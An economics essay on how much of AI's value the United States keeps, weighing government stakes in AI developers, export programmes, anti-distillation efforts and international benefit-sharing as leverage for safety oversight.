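A government that buys shares at a fair price gains nothing at first, because it pays what they are worth. If it gets them free, the country gains only what foreign shareholders lose. Let *x* be the part of the company that the government receives, and let *P*, *t* and *f* again stand for profit, the tax rate and the fraction in foreign hands. Then

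**national gain = *x* × *f* × (1 − *t*) × *P***

At its latest quarterly pace, Nvidia makes an operating profit of $310 billion a year, or $245 billion after 21% tax. A free 10% stake would give the government a claim on about $24.5 billion of that. If foreigners own 32% of Nvidia, the country would gain only $7.8 billion, and the rest of the government's gain would come from American shareholders.

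Proposals for AI developers follow the same logic but aim to share the money with the public. In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had discussed donating 1% to 5% of its equity to a "Public Wealth Fund" that would share AI's returns with citizens, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other leading developers to give 5% as well, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. As of June, Anthropic was not taking part.

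Senator Bernie Sanders went much further and introduced a bill for a 50% public stake in the major AI companies. He valued the stake at $7 trillion, which is about $20,000 for each American. In the newsletter essay *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that technology companies are very different from the industries behind existing public funds such as Norway's, which invests oil revenue.

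The next table applies free stakes of 5% and 50% to the middle case, in which AI produces a worldwide gain of 100 units and developers earn 12.5 of them as profit.

| Public stake in developers | Government's income from tax and shares | Total American gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 49.8 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 51.2 |

Even a 50% stake raises the country's gain by less than 3%, so by the threshold formula it should hardly affect how much risk the country accepts. But it nearly quadruples what the government itself receives from developers' profits. Officials who cared mainly about the budget would have much more to lose from a rule that slowed developers down. If the fund paid a yearly dividend to every citizen, voters might feel the same way.

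*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict between owning a company and regulating it. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman) suggests that developers may be offering shares partly as insurance against regulation. A 5% stake would be cheap insurance if it made the government reluctant to impose costly rules.

Public ownership could also help safety if the shares came with votes, board seats or access to information about dangerous models. Intel's deal is not a promising precedent, because the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters.

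### Selling more abroad and stopping copies

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for particular countries, and selected packages can get federal loans and guarantees. In April 2026, the White House still listed technology exports among its main routes to American dominance in AI.

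Exports increase what the United States earns, but not the share of the value it keeps. In the middle case, doubling foreign use raises the American gain by about 3 units, while the share falls from half to just over a third. The programme also gives the United States more reason to move fast, since buyers want the latest models. It could support safety if the packages came with security standards, or if developers feared that an accident would drive foreign customers away.

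Officials have also begun to act on distillation by accusing Chinese companies of it. The accusations alone don't stop copying, but they could lead to sanctions or stricter checks on who opens accounts.

Even a successful campaign against distillation would not add much to American income. In the earlier illustration, distillation cost a developer about $2.7 billion per model. Stopping it would restore that profit, and the United States would keep 84% of it. But American customers, who account for two-thirds of sales, would pay higher prices, so the country's net gain would be about $0.5 billion.

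A longer lead has mixed effects on risk. It is worth more money, which rewards speed, but it also gives the leader more time for safety work and limits the spread of models that have another developer's abilities without its safeguards.

Countries without a leading developer are also trying to keep more of AI's economic value. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, with a $10 billion venture fund, and the United Arab Emirates is building data centres with OpenAI and Nvidia, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. These projects could keep some of the spending and profit at home, but they also increase the number of governments that want AI to grow quickly.

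### Could sharing the gains make oversight easier?

On a more hopeful view, leakage makes cooperation easier. In the middle case, people outside the United States receive about half of the gain from American AI, and they would suffer most of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe. So their governments have good reason to want AI that is available and safe, and to help pay for inspections and safety research. They also have some leverage, because American developers need foreign customers and depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

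Most of the benefit now comes without conditions. A German company gains just as much from using Claude whether or not Germany joins an agreement on AI safety. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they agreed not to build weapons and to accept inspections.

A similar bargain over AI could be powerful. If American developers halved foreign use in the middle case, the American gain would fall by less than 2 units, while everyone else's would fall by about 21. Other countries should therefore be willing to concede a lot for reliable access to the best models. Open-weight models weaken American leverage, because a country that lost access to Claude could run a Chinese model that was only a few months behind. The bargain would do little to restrain the United States unless inspectors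 could examine American developers too.

Current proposals for sharing the benefits internationally are more modest. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In July 2025, China proposed a Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, partly as a way to help poorer countries gain access to AI. These proposals could spread the benefits more evenly, but would not by themselves give poorer countries a say in what frontier developers build.

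The UN fund is also very small compared with what foreigners already gain. On the earlier assumptions, consumers outside the United States receive a surplus of roughly $183 billion to $366 billion a year, so the fund's $3 billion would add 1% or 2%. But the fund could reach people who have no access now. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of worldwide AI use in 2024, partly because many people there lack electricity.

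A windfall clause would share developers' profits instead. If developers gave away a tenth of their after-tax profit in the middle case, other countries would receive about 1 unit, compared with the 41 units that foreign users already gain from low prices. The clause might still reduce the incentive to race.

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. It shows that Washington will work with other countries when it sees an advantage. The Council of Economic Advisers presents the partnership as a way to secure supplies and growth, so it is not yet a model for sharing oversight of dangerous systems.

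Sharing the gains can also give more countries a reason to support fast AI development. South Korea and Taiwan now depend heavily on sales of AI hardware. A slowdown in AI development would hurt both countries badly, perhaps more than the United States relative to the size of their economies. Their governments may therefore be among the last to ask for a pause, even though they have as much reason as anyone to fear a catastrophe.
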